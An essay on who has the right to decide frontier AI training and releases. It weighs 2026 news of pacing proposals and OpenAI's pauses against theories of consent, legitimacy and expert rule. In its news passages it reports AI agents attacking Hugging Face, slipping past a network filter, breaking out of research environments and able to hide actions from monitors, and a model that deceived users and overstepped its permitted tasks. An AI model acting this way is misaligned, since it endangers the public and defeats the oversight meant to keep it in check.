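# Who Should Decide High-Impact AI Choices, and When a Few Advocates Act for Everyone

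## The decisions at stake and who makes them now

A high-impact AI choice is a decision about developing or releasing artificial intelligence (AI) whose effects reach many people who took no part in it and may be hard to reverse. The most disputed choices concern general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable of these models. The newsletter writer Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026) that two American companies dominate progress: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

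The effects are hard to reverse. A company can switch off its own service, but it cannot undo what people have already done with a model or recall a stolen copy.

### Four kinds of choice

Company leaders decide when to start pretraining a model, and no US regulator has to approve it. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, the process of adjusting the numbers inside a model until it performs well. In late 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Investors can withhold money from a training run, staff can resign over it and outside experts can publish warnings, but none of them decides when it starts.

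Company leaders also decide whether to release a model to customers or the public, though a government can intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. It cited national security concerns but, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted, did not define them. The order restricted access to models that Anthropic had already built, and it set no general rule that developers must ask permission before releasing a model. Customers, funders and campaign groups can press companies to release a model earlier or later.

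A less visible choice is how likely and how severe a harm must be before a company holds a model back. Nobody makes this choice for the public as a whole; each developer sets its own bar, taking ordinary product concerns into account. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* recounts an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and not having it turn lazy whenever it meets an obstacle. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds at which training or deployment must stop unless safety has kept up, though he proposes no values for them.

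The fourth kind is a decision to pause or ban a line of work. Any developer can pause its own work, but a ban on all companies in a country needs a legislature, and a worldwide ban needs an agreement among governments. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Unless such a law passes, no one decides for the whole industry, and if one company pauses, its rivals can continue. Voters can influence any of the four choices only indirectly, through the legislators they elect.

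### September 2026: a call to slow down, a pause and a shelved release

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their abilities. That month, employees of several AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development (Fortune, 2026). In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

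On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had been speeding up progress since roughly the summer. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of study would greatly reduce the risk.

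Pacing, as Amodei defined it, did not mean halting training. He proposed that

1. each developer give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments;
2. developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, for which they would need government support;
3. democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

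Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, the only one a single company could take alone. The other two were requests to people he does not control.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that his company had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads the rival developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Neither man committed to the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Two governments were less receptive. President Donald Trump refused a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto.

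On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was meant to work from an offline copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the company's network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI said it paused because of a fault in its own controls. The pause came eight days after Amodei's essay, but the timing is weak evidence that the essay caused it.

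On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that in internal tests the model deceived users more often than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

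OpenAI announced both decisions in the company's name. Jain explained the second, but the news reports do not identify the person or committee that made either one. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a general account of procedure that OpenAI published in November, says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review such determinations and that the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open whether either body looked at GPT-6.1 Astra. If anyone had the standing to overrule the company's managers, it was probably that committee, which is also within OpenAI's own structure. The accounts do not mention OpenAI consulting any regulator or legislature. The company paused even though Trump opposed a slowdown.

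In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) call an entity in this position a "unilateral authority", meaning that it can make decisions within some area without meaningful checks on its power. They grade decisions from level 0, where such an authority holds all the formal power, to level 5, where it has handed over even the choice of when and how to consult the public. They suggest that a decision on releasing a model could sit at level 2, where a representative group of citizens would make the decision and it would stand unless the company vetoed it by a procedure fixed in advance. On the public record, OpenAI's decisions of September 2026 sit at level 0.

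### What has happened since

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it then made repairs and tightened its network. The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had disclosed weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness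 affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that evaluators had begun work inside the company and that a White House accord had since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. He still rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but he now asked for legislation. His outline would let regulators block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk, and would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. According to Diario TI's summary, he considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

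Anthropic's own waiting period, which it calls an experiment, is 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer was so small it left him nearly speechless. Casar had a different complaint, writing that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

### Power, right and competence

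The two complaints differ because they answer different questions. People debating AI often confuse who has the power to decide, who has the right to decide, and who would decide well.

Power is the easiest to establish. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped its own training and later restarted it, so it had the power to do both. Whether it had the right to settle matters of such wide concern alone is a separate question, and one central to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a reply to Amodei. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he questioned whether the industry should police itself. He observed that Amodei, while calling for restraint, ran the company that was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Whether the industry should police itself remains an open question even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

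The evidence on competence is mixed. OpenAI had the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, and an outsider without them could hardly have judged the model as well. But the company's safety case for the September training run wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Häggström's objection also concerns competence, because he thinks 14 days is a bad answer and, on his reasoning, it would be just as bad if a parliament had chosen it.

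In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI moves much faster than political institutions, so companies should set standards together while legislators work. This is a fair argument for companies to act before laws are passed, but it doesn't give them standing to settle the matter for good. Amodei seems to accept this when he writes that society must have a say and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

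The second of the three things is legitimacy. A person or body has legitimacy when it has the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept even when they disagree with it. Someone who loses a fair trial may think the verdict is wrong and still have reason to comply. Legitimacy is different from actual acceptance, since a population may put up with a ruler who seized office or refuse to recognise an honest election. Even if many people were glad that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, their approval would not by itself show that OpenAI had the right to make that decision.

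### Pressing for speed and pressing for restraint

Many of those who try to influence these choices work for single-issue groups, which judge policy mainly by its effect on one outcome, such as catastrophic risk, innovation or the safety of children. The term is neutral. A democracy has many such groups, and they may know their subject better than anyone. The difficulty begins when a group's one outcome settles a question in which other people have other things at stake.

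The same difficulty arises whether the group wants to speed AI up or slow it down. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, much of the harm from a long delay would fall on people who are ill now. If he is right about the swarms, a fast release would endanger people who never wanted the product. Neither campaigners for a ban nor investors have asked everyone who would be affected. Continuing at the present speed is also a choice, though it is rarely announced.

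Both sides also accuse others of self-interest. The investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. Amodei answered that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to expect any regulation to slow technology and end in regulatory capture, where the regulated industry's influence leads to policy that goes against the public interest. People outside that circle, he said, see regulation as a restraint on corporate power. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought both views too simple because much depends on what the regulation contains.

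People who favour restraint can argue that the two sides should be treated differently because a catastrophe, unlike a pause, is irreversible. Their opponents can reply that some consequences of delay are permanent too, including deaths that earlier treatments would have prevented and, according to Amodei, the danger that an authoritarian state builds the technology first. How much weight each loss deserves depends on probabilities that nobody knows well and on values that people do not share. Strong convictions about these probabilities or values do not give a chief executive or a campaigner the right to decide for everyone else.

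## What would give anyone the right to decide for everyone

Philosophers and political scientists have given several accounts of what makes a decision legitimate, and one example is enough to test them. Suppose a developer in California has trained a model that finds software flaws better than most specialists do, and its managers are deciding whether to release it worldwide. Hospitals and banks could use it to repair their systems, but criminals could use it to break into them. Most of the people who could gain or lose have never dealt with the company.

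### Consent

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. Since hardly anyone formally agrees to be governed, he also counted tacit consent, which a person gives by owning land in a country or even by travelling on its roads. David Hume objected in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor labourer who cannot afford to emigrate has not chosen to stay, any more than a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep has chosen to obey the captain.

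The company's customers consent, in a way, when they accept its terms of service. But a patient whose medical records are stolen with the model's help never accepted anything, and could not have avoided the risk by refusing to use the product. Lack of consent is the main complaint in Truthdig's polemical opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. The piece notes that in 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* about a plan to let wide swaths of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, which OpenAI never created. Its claim that the public has had no input at all is overstated, since some developers have consulted people on how their models should behave, though that is far from asking the world's permission to release a model.

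No decision could meet the standard of unanimous consent. One refusal among 8.1 billion people would block the model's release. It would also block a worldwide ban, because people who want the model did not agree to go without it. Consent works well for surgery, where a refusal leaves everyone else as they were, but it cannot settle a question on which every answer, including delay, imposes something on somebody.

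Many philosophers have therefore focused on what people could reasonably accept rather than what they actually agreed to. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), held that officials use power legitimately when they act under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. On this view, legitimacy depends mostly on the procedure and less on each individual's agreement.

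### A fair procedure

On most accounts, a fair procedure gives people an equal say. Thomas Christiano's argument for this in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the premise that people disagree about what justice requires, and that each of them is fallible and inclined to favour what suits them. Anyone who overrides a fair vote puts their own judgement above everyone else's, so the losing side has a reason to comply even if the majority was wrong.

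Rawls added a requirement that officials justify decisions on fundamental questions with public reasons, meaning reasons that citizens of different religions and philosophies could accept. A company gives such a reason when it says hospitals need its model to find flaws before thieves do, but the fact that a rival launches in March is, by itself, a reason only for the company's owners.

The Californian company fails the test of equal say because its directors answer to shareholders, who vote according to how many shares they hold. A legislature that debated the release in public would give its own citizens a much more equal say, but it would still give no vote to people at a hospital in Kenya.

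In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that procedure also matters because developers who decide for others without listening to them fail to treat them as equals, which is wrong even when the decision turns out well. They support this with a 2019 experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. People did not think the algorithm fairer when its rules were explained, but they did when they could discuss and change the division, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as a sign that people value having a voice, but they concede that participants may have noticed that the original division was already the best one. Either way, the experiment measured how fair the procedure seemed, which is evidence about acceptance, and a company could also win acceptance by holding consultations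 it means to ignore.

### Good results

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued for judging authority by its results. Roughly, a person has authority over others if they would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, to follow that person's directives than to rely on their own judgement. On this account, a patient has reason to follow a good pharmacist's instructions even though nobody elected the pharmacist.

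If the company judged releases better than governments or the public could, it might have some authority on Raz's account. But outsiders would need evidence of this, and the company holds most of it. There is also no agreed measure of a good release. Wielinga and Buijsman offer the contrasting case of a criminal trial, where everybody knows that the aim is to convict the guilty and only the guilty. People who want new medicines soon and people who fear a collapse of computer networks could agree on every fact about the model and still rank the outcomes differently.

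*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates instrumental reasons against expert rule, such as that it would deepen inequality, from non-instrumental ones, such as that it imposes values on people or dominates them. A company whose releases had all gone well could cite that record against the charge of harming the public, but it would still have to answer the charge of imposing its values.

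### Input, output and throughput

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf thought that real governments draw their legitimacy from both procedure and results. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), he distinguished input legitimacy, or government by the people, in which decisions reflect what citizens want, from output legitimacy, or government for the people, in which decisions effectively promote the common welfare. He thought the European Union had to rely mostly on output legitimacy because Europeans lacked the sense of common identity that makes a minority willing to lose a vote. In his view, this could work for problems whose solution benefits nearly everyone, but it was a poor basis for policies that take from some people and give to others.

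The world has even less of a common identity than Europe. An international standard for reporting software flaws could perhaps be justified by its results alone, because almost everybody wants flaws reported. Releasing the Californian model would create winners and losers, and justification by results is weakest in such cases.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added a third term, throughput, for the quality of the process between input and output. It covers whether the process is effective, transparent and open to the people concerned, and whether those who run it have to account for it. Schmidt argued that bad throughput can undermine input and output legitimacy, but good throughput cannot replace them. Much of what the companies offered in September 2026 was throughput. Evaluators with an employee's access can check whether a company keeps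 its promises, but this gives the hospital in Kenya no say in what the company promises.

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguish access to political power from its exercise, and argue that rule by the people involves both. They observe that Google and the European Union have each set a rule that AI should not reinforce biases. Even if the wording is the same, it may matter a good deal for democracy which of them makes the rule.

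### Everyone whom the decision affects

A procedure that gives everyone an equal say must specify who counts as "everyone". The usual answer is the all-affected principle, which says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin showed how far this principle reaches in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007).

1. A group cannot settle its own membership by a vote, because somebody would first have to settle who may vote on that. It needs a principle, and shared interests are the most plausible one. They are also the best reason for letting neighbours govern themselves together.
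2. "Affected" cannot mean affected by the option that wins. If the company holds the model back, the Kenyan hospital stays as it was and had no claim to take part; if the company releases it, the hospital had a claim all along. Nobody could draw up the list of voters until the vote was over.
3. The voters must therefore include everyone whom any option on the agenda might affect.
4. Somebody also chooses the agenda, and leaving an option off it has effects too. So the voters must include everyone whom any possible option might affect.
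5. That gives nearly everyone in the world a claim to a say in nearly everything.

Goodin accepted that this is impractical and, as a second best, discussed limits on what a smaller electorate may do to outsiders. His conclusion looks absurd for a town's parking rules, but much less strange for a powerful model sold in every country, which might plausibly affect everyone by the third step.

Leaving the matter to one democracy would exclude most of the world from the decision. If 60% of a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States, supports the release, that is 204 million people, or about 2.5% of a world population of 8.1 billion. Even unanimous support would amount to only 4.2%. The other 95.8% may well agree with the majority, but nobody has asked them. The same percentages apply if the 60% vote to ban the model and people elsewhere lose a tool they wanted.

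In a 1983 essay, Frederick Whelan called the difficulty in Goodin's first step the boundary problem. AI makes it worse because people dispute the facts that determine who is affected. Everyone belongs in the electorate if the model could bring down networks worldwide, but perhaps only its customers and competitors do if it is ordinary software. Whoever estimates the danger therefore also draws the boundary, and a person with strong views on the danger will tend to draw it where those views imply.

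Being affected by a decision may also not be enough to give someone a say in it. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when four men propose to the same woman, her answer affects all of them deeply, but none of them gets a vote. Some decisions belong to one person by right, and a company could claim the same right over its own product, though the claim is weak where the product can injure people who never bought it.

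Some theorists prefer the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people whom an authority forces to comply. The release forces nobody to use the model, so foreigners would get no vote on it. They might have a better claim to a say over the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which used the force of law to keep foreign nationals away from Anthropic's models. Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that border controls coerce outsiders as well as citizens, and his reasoning might extend to such an order. It is hard to believe that people deserve a say when a government denies them a model but not when a company exposes them to one.

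### A say in proportion to stake

*Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, proposes making the all-affected principle a matter of degree, so that people's power over a decision is proportional to their stake in it. One person, one vote is then correct in the special case where everyone has an equal stake.

Under the proposal, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total well-being, provided everyone votes for what is better for them. Suppose that the release would benefit 60 people by 1 unit of well-being each and harm 40 people by 3 units each. With equal votes, release wins by 60 to 40, and total well-being falls by 60. If each vote counts in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose, release fails by 60 to 120. If *d* is the difference that release makes to a person, positive for a gain and negative for a loss, then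 each person's weighted vote equals *d*, and adding up the votes gives the total change in well-being.

In practice somebody would have to measure the stakes, and every group would have a reason to exaggerate its own. If money counts in the same way as health, the company's investors could claim a larger stake per head than almost anyone. The weights also depend on how dangerous the release is, which is disputed. If it might kill anyone anywhere, everybody's stake is enormous and roughly equal, and the scheme comes close to a world vote with equal ballots. If the danger is small, the stakes and weights vary widely. The boundary problem returns in a more detailed form, since somebody has to decide how much each person is affected as well as whether they are. The proposal may be more useful as a check on existing arrangements. If a hospital system that could lose its records has no influence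 and a shareholder has a great deal, something has gone wrong, whatever the exact weights should be.

### People not yet born

Some effects of a release may outlast everyone alive today. People not yet born cannot consent or vote. The choice may also affect who is born, so people who later object to it might not have existed without it.

Several proposals would give future people a representative. Andrew Dobson suggested in 1996 that environmental organisations elect some members of parliament on their behalf. Tyler John and William MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), proposed among other things an upper house to protect future generations. Actual institutions have been weaker. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but never refilled the post after the first term. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who reviews the work of public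 bodies and makes recommendations but cannot veto anything.

The main objection is that whoever speaks for future people gains a power that nobody can check. A member of parliament who misjudges the voters may lose the next election, but a spokesman for people born in 2200 faces no such risk. One spokesman might say that they would want the model released because it will make them healthier and richer, and another that they would want it stopped because it could prevent them from ever being born. Neither will ever hear from the people concerned. If each present and future person counts for one vote, someone who votes for a trillion future people holds about 99.2% of the total and can outvote all 8.1 billion people alive today.

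This objection is strong against giving such a representative a veto, or votes in proportion to the number of people represented. It is weaker against a right to delay a decision, or to demand a published answer to a question about long-term effects. Living voters could still overrule the representative, but someone would at least have raised the point. The drawback is that voters could overrule the interests of future people whenever those interests are inconvenient, much as they can now.

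### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

A company that released the Californian model to the world might well claim to be democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, find that people use the phrase for four different things:

- **Use:** making AI easy for many people to use, as Microsoft promised when it spoke of putting intelligence into every application.
- **Development:** helping more people to build and modify AI. More than 1,000 volunteers worked on BLOOM, a language model that handles 46 languages.
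- **Profits:** spreading the money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to donate part of its profits once they passed a level such as 1% of the world's economic output.
- **Governance:** spreading influence over decisions about whether and how people develop, share and use AI.

Only governance concerns the right to decide, and it can conflict with the other senses of democratisation. A tool for discovering drugs directly benefits a fairly small circle of researchers, but someone else could use it to design toxins. If the public preferred to restrict it, giving everyone access would democratise its use while making its governance undemocratic. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider access is only good if it serves the interests and values of the people it affects. An essay from New Global Politics similarly argues that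 access only partly realises democratic ideals, because a free and equal procedure for deciding together matters most.

Stability AI, which makes image generators, shows how easily the senses are confused. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, warned against a "centralised, unelected entity" controlling the most powerful technology, and gave this as a reason to let anyone download his company's model. His own unelected company made that high-stakes decision, and Seger and colleagues note that he did not discuss who should make it. The public also cannot always correct a release afterwards. Meta restricted its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, but somebody leaked it publicly within about a week.

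In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) treat democratic governance of AI as a right. They borrow from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who claimed that city dwellers have a right to shape their city instead of leaving it to planners. They argue that every person and community AI affects should likewise have the power to help set its objectives and acceptable risks, which goes well beyond a right to an explanation or a correction. They make the familiar democratic argument, and add that the public produced much of the data that models learn from and that a few owners of AI could narrow what whole societies come to believe.

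The argument from data is attractive because, unlike the all-affected principle, it rests on past contributions rather than predictions about harm. But it supports a share of the profits at least as well as it supports a vote on safety, and people who have never been online contributed little data but may be just as exposed to harm. Mushkani and colleagues recognize that consultations can invite people in without giving them power, but they are less clear about how everyone with this right could exercise it over a single release.

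### The case against democratising AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call is weakly grounded, because it does not answer any real demand for legitimacy, and that wider participation duplicates existing governance. He also argues that participation takes so many resources that it creates injustices of its own, that it is morally short-sighted because a participating public overlooks things too, and that it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompted the call. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic than add new rounds of participation.

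The all-subjected principle lends some support to the first objection, because software that people can decline to use does not rule them as a law does. Wielinga and Buijsman would reply that people can be dominated without a law, when others shape the conditions of their lives without having to listen to them. This seems right for the Californian model, because the hospital in Kenya cannot decline the risk of a break-in.

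Whether new forms of participation would duplicate existing democratic control depends on the choice. Employment law already covers hiring software in many countries, but no American regulator has to approve the training of frontier models, so there is much less to duplicate there. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* answers the objection differently, arguing that people who rely on external democratic control underestimate how far AI already influences democratic processes. This is a reason to protect those processes, but new forms of participation would be open to the same influence.

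Ovadya and colleagues argue that, for several critical decisions, democratic processes would cost a company far less than late compliance with regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. This argument appeals to the company's interest, and they assert the comparison without measuring it. It also leaves out the time that participants give up, and people with two jobs have the least to spare. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight common sceptical arguments as traps that seem plausible at first but are mistaken, though they grant that democratising AI may well have drawbacks.

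Himmelreich's case is stronger against involving the public in everything, from a chatbot's design to its updates, than against giving the public a say in a few decisions with very large effects. His own remedy may suit those decisions quite well. Within one country, an agency that answers to elected legislators, publishes its reasons and can refuse a release would satisfy much of what the procedural accounts require.

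### Whether to build it at all

Each of these proposals assumes that somebody has already built the model. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, think that publics should first decide whether they want artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They object that the debate has been about safeguards, when the public has never agreed to AGI at all. At present, they argue, a few people at a few companies are making that choice, and no board of directors can represent all the societies that AGI would transform, however good the intentions behind the company's structure. Harvard's Ash Center published a near-identical version of the paper as *AGI and Democracy*.

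Lazar and Pascal welcome AI companies' efforts to gather public input but distinguish this from public control. A company that invites input still decides which questions to ask, and once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, their financial interests will determine the agenda. If publics did choose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want strong democratic oversight and a publicly funded developer alongside the private ones.

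Lazar and Pascal also worry about what would happen even if AGI were perfectly safe and obedient. A system better than most people at every cognitive task would also be better at governing. Officials would hand it one task after another, then let it choose the tasks, and finally let it set priorities. Democracy could end this way without anyone voting to end it. How likely this is depends on how readily institutions would give up their powers, and they see the existing deference to flawed computer systems as a warning sign.

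The essay cites human cloning as proof that societies can decline a technology. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because human cloning never promised profits or military advantages close to those that companies and governments expect from AGI. The essay also refers to "democratic publics" without explaining how to combine their answers. If Americans said yes and Europeans said no, the boundary problem would return, and so would the 2.5%. The proposal does change when the public decides. Once a company has trained its model, it can ask the public only how to release it, and its investors are already waiting to get their money back.

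## How far expert knowledge justifies expert rule

Expert rule means giving people with more knowledge more power to decide, not just a duty to advise. Hardly anyone openly proposes it for AI, but frontier developers practise something close to it when their own researchers judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

### The case for leaving the choice to experts

Judging whether a model that finds software flaws is fit for release requires knowing which tests its makers ran, whether the model could have recognised the tests and behaved better during them, and how well banks and hospitals could defend themselves. Few legislators could find a mistake in a report on those tests. Experts inside a company can also act fast. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff stopped their training run faster than any parliament could have.

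Voters have little reason to catch up with experts. One vote almost never changes a result, so a citizen who spends a month reading about AI safety tests will almost certainly not affect the outcome. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues that the resulting ignorance makes universal suffrage unjust. He compares voters to a jury that ignores the evidence, believes a bizarre conspiracy theory, or convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that nobody should enforce such a jury's verdict, even if it happens to be right and other juries do their job well. From this he draws a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, when the decision comes from incompetent or unreasonable people or from an incompetent process. Governments make such decisions all the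 time, and voters choose governments, so he thinks the principle covers voters too.

In that paper he proposes an exam to keep badly informed citizens from voting. A Cato Institute review of his later book *Against Democracy* mentions two other measures: extra votes for people who pass an exam, and a council of knowledgeable people that could veto any democratic decision. A council would suit AI better than an exam, since it could block a reckless release that an elected government had allowed.

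Brennan's competence principle applies to experts as well as voters, and to each decision separately. If OpenAI was careless in wrongly assuming that its model could not reach the live internet, a good record on earlier training runs would not excuse it. Brennan's wording covers only decisions backed by force, but his reason for the principle, that nobody should impose undue risks on people who cannot escape them, also applies to a product release.

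### Why being right does not make someone the boss

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better, but he denies that this knowledge gives them power over anyone. He calls the inference from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy, and his standard reply to it is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon, for example, may be right that a patient needs an operation, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

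Estlund supports the point with an example from religion. Suppose that one religion is true and its believers know best how people should live. If knowledge gave a right to rule, they would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people with reasonable doubts about the religion. He therefore requires a justification for power that all "qualified" points of view could accept. These exclude the views of the crazy and the vicious but include those of many people who are simply mistaken. He leaves open exactly which views qualify, although this strongly affects which justifications succeed.

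The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed, but replied in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses can justify their authority. In his view, democratic authority is justified because democratic procedure tends to get things right more often than chance, and no more accurate procedure is acceptable to all qualified views. Fairness alone would not be enough, since flipping a coin is also fair.

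Brennan replies that he never claimed experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people should not. But he concedes that reasonable people will disagree about where competence begins, so any exam would fail Estlund's test. He defends restricted voting as the lesser injustice. Readers will side with him over Estlund if they think being at the mercy of ignorant voters is worse than officially classing some people as unfit.

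The strongest objection to expert rule over AI may be one that Estlund raised against giving educated people extra votes. People who pass a test of knowledge may share a hidden bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. Employees of frontier developers chose to build these systems and often own shares in the companies. Many members of AI safety groups joined because they already feared the systems. An outsider could reasonably hesitate to put either group in charge, though neither fact shows that either group is wrong. A contributor to Reason who accepts much of Brennan's criticism of voters suspects that nobody knows enough to make rule by the knowledgeable work.

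### Whether a large group would decide better

Estlund defends democracy while granting that experts might decide better, a concession Landemore (2012) does not make in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*. She argues that a group's success at solving problems depends less on how clever its members are than on how differently they think, and that including more people usually brings in more ways of thinking. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts lead the others to pool what they noticed and abandon a wrong verdict.

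Her argument relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the theorem with a small example, adapted here. A problem has four possible solutions, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Anna can improve the first into the second and the third into the fourth, but she cannot improve the second. Ben can only improve the second into the third. If each starts equally often from each solution, Anna averages 0.75 and Ben about 0.69, so Anna is the better problem-solver. Yet a hundred copies of Anna starting from the worst solution get no further than 1/2, whereas Anna and Ben together go from 1/4 to 1/2 to 3/4 to 1.

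Romaniega thinks the example shows how little the theorem proves. The pair succeeded because Ben had an ability that Anna lacked exactly where she needed it. The theorem also assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse, no single expert always finds the best one, and any solution short of the best can be improved by somebody. Under assumptions he considers more realistic, ability beats diversity. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015), however, attributes some misguided criticism of the theorem to inaccurate informal versions of it.

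The theorem also assumes that everyone ranks the solutions in the same order, which matters more for AI than the other assumptions. If Anna most wants an early release and Ben most wants none, taking turns won't lead them to a shared answer. The theorem may be a reason to put network engineers, hospital managers and criminologists on one panel when the question is how an attack would unfold, but it can't settle how much danger is worth accepting for a cure. Landemore herself warns that majority voting amplifies errors that most voters share, which is a worry with AI because many people know it mainly from films and headlines.

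### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have long argued that experts cannot keep values out of their work. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence is conclusive, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want stronger proof that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

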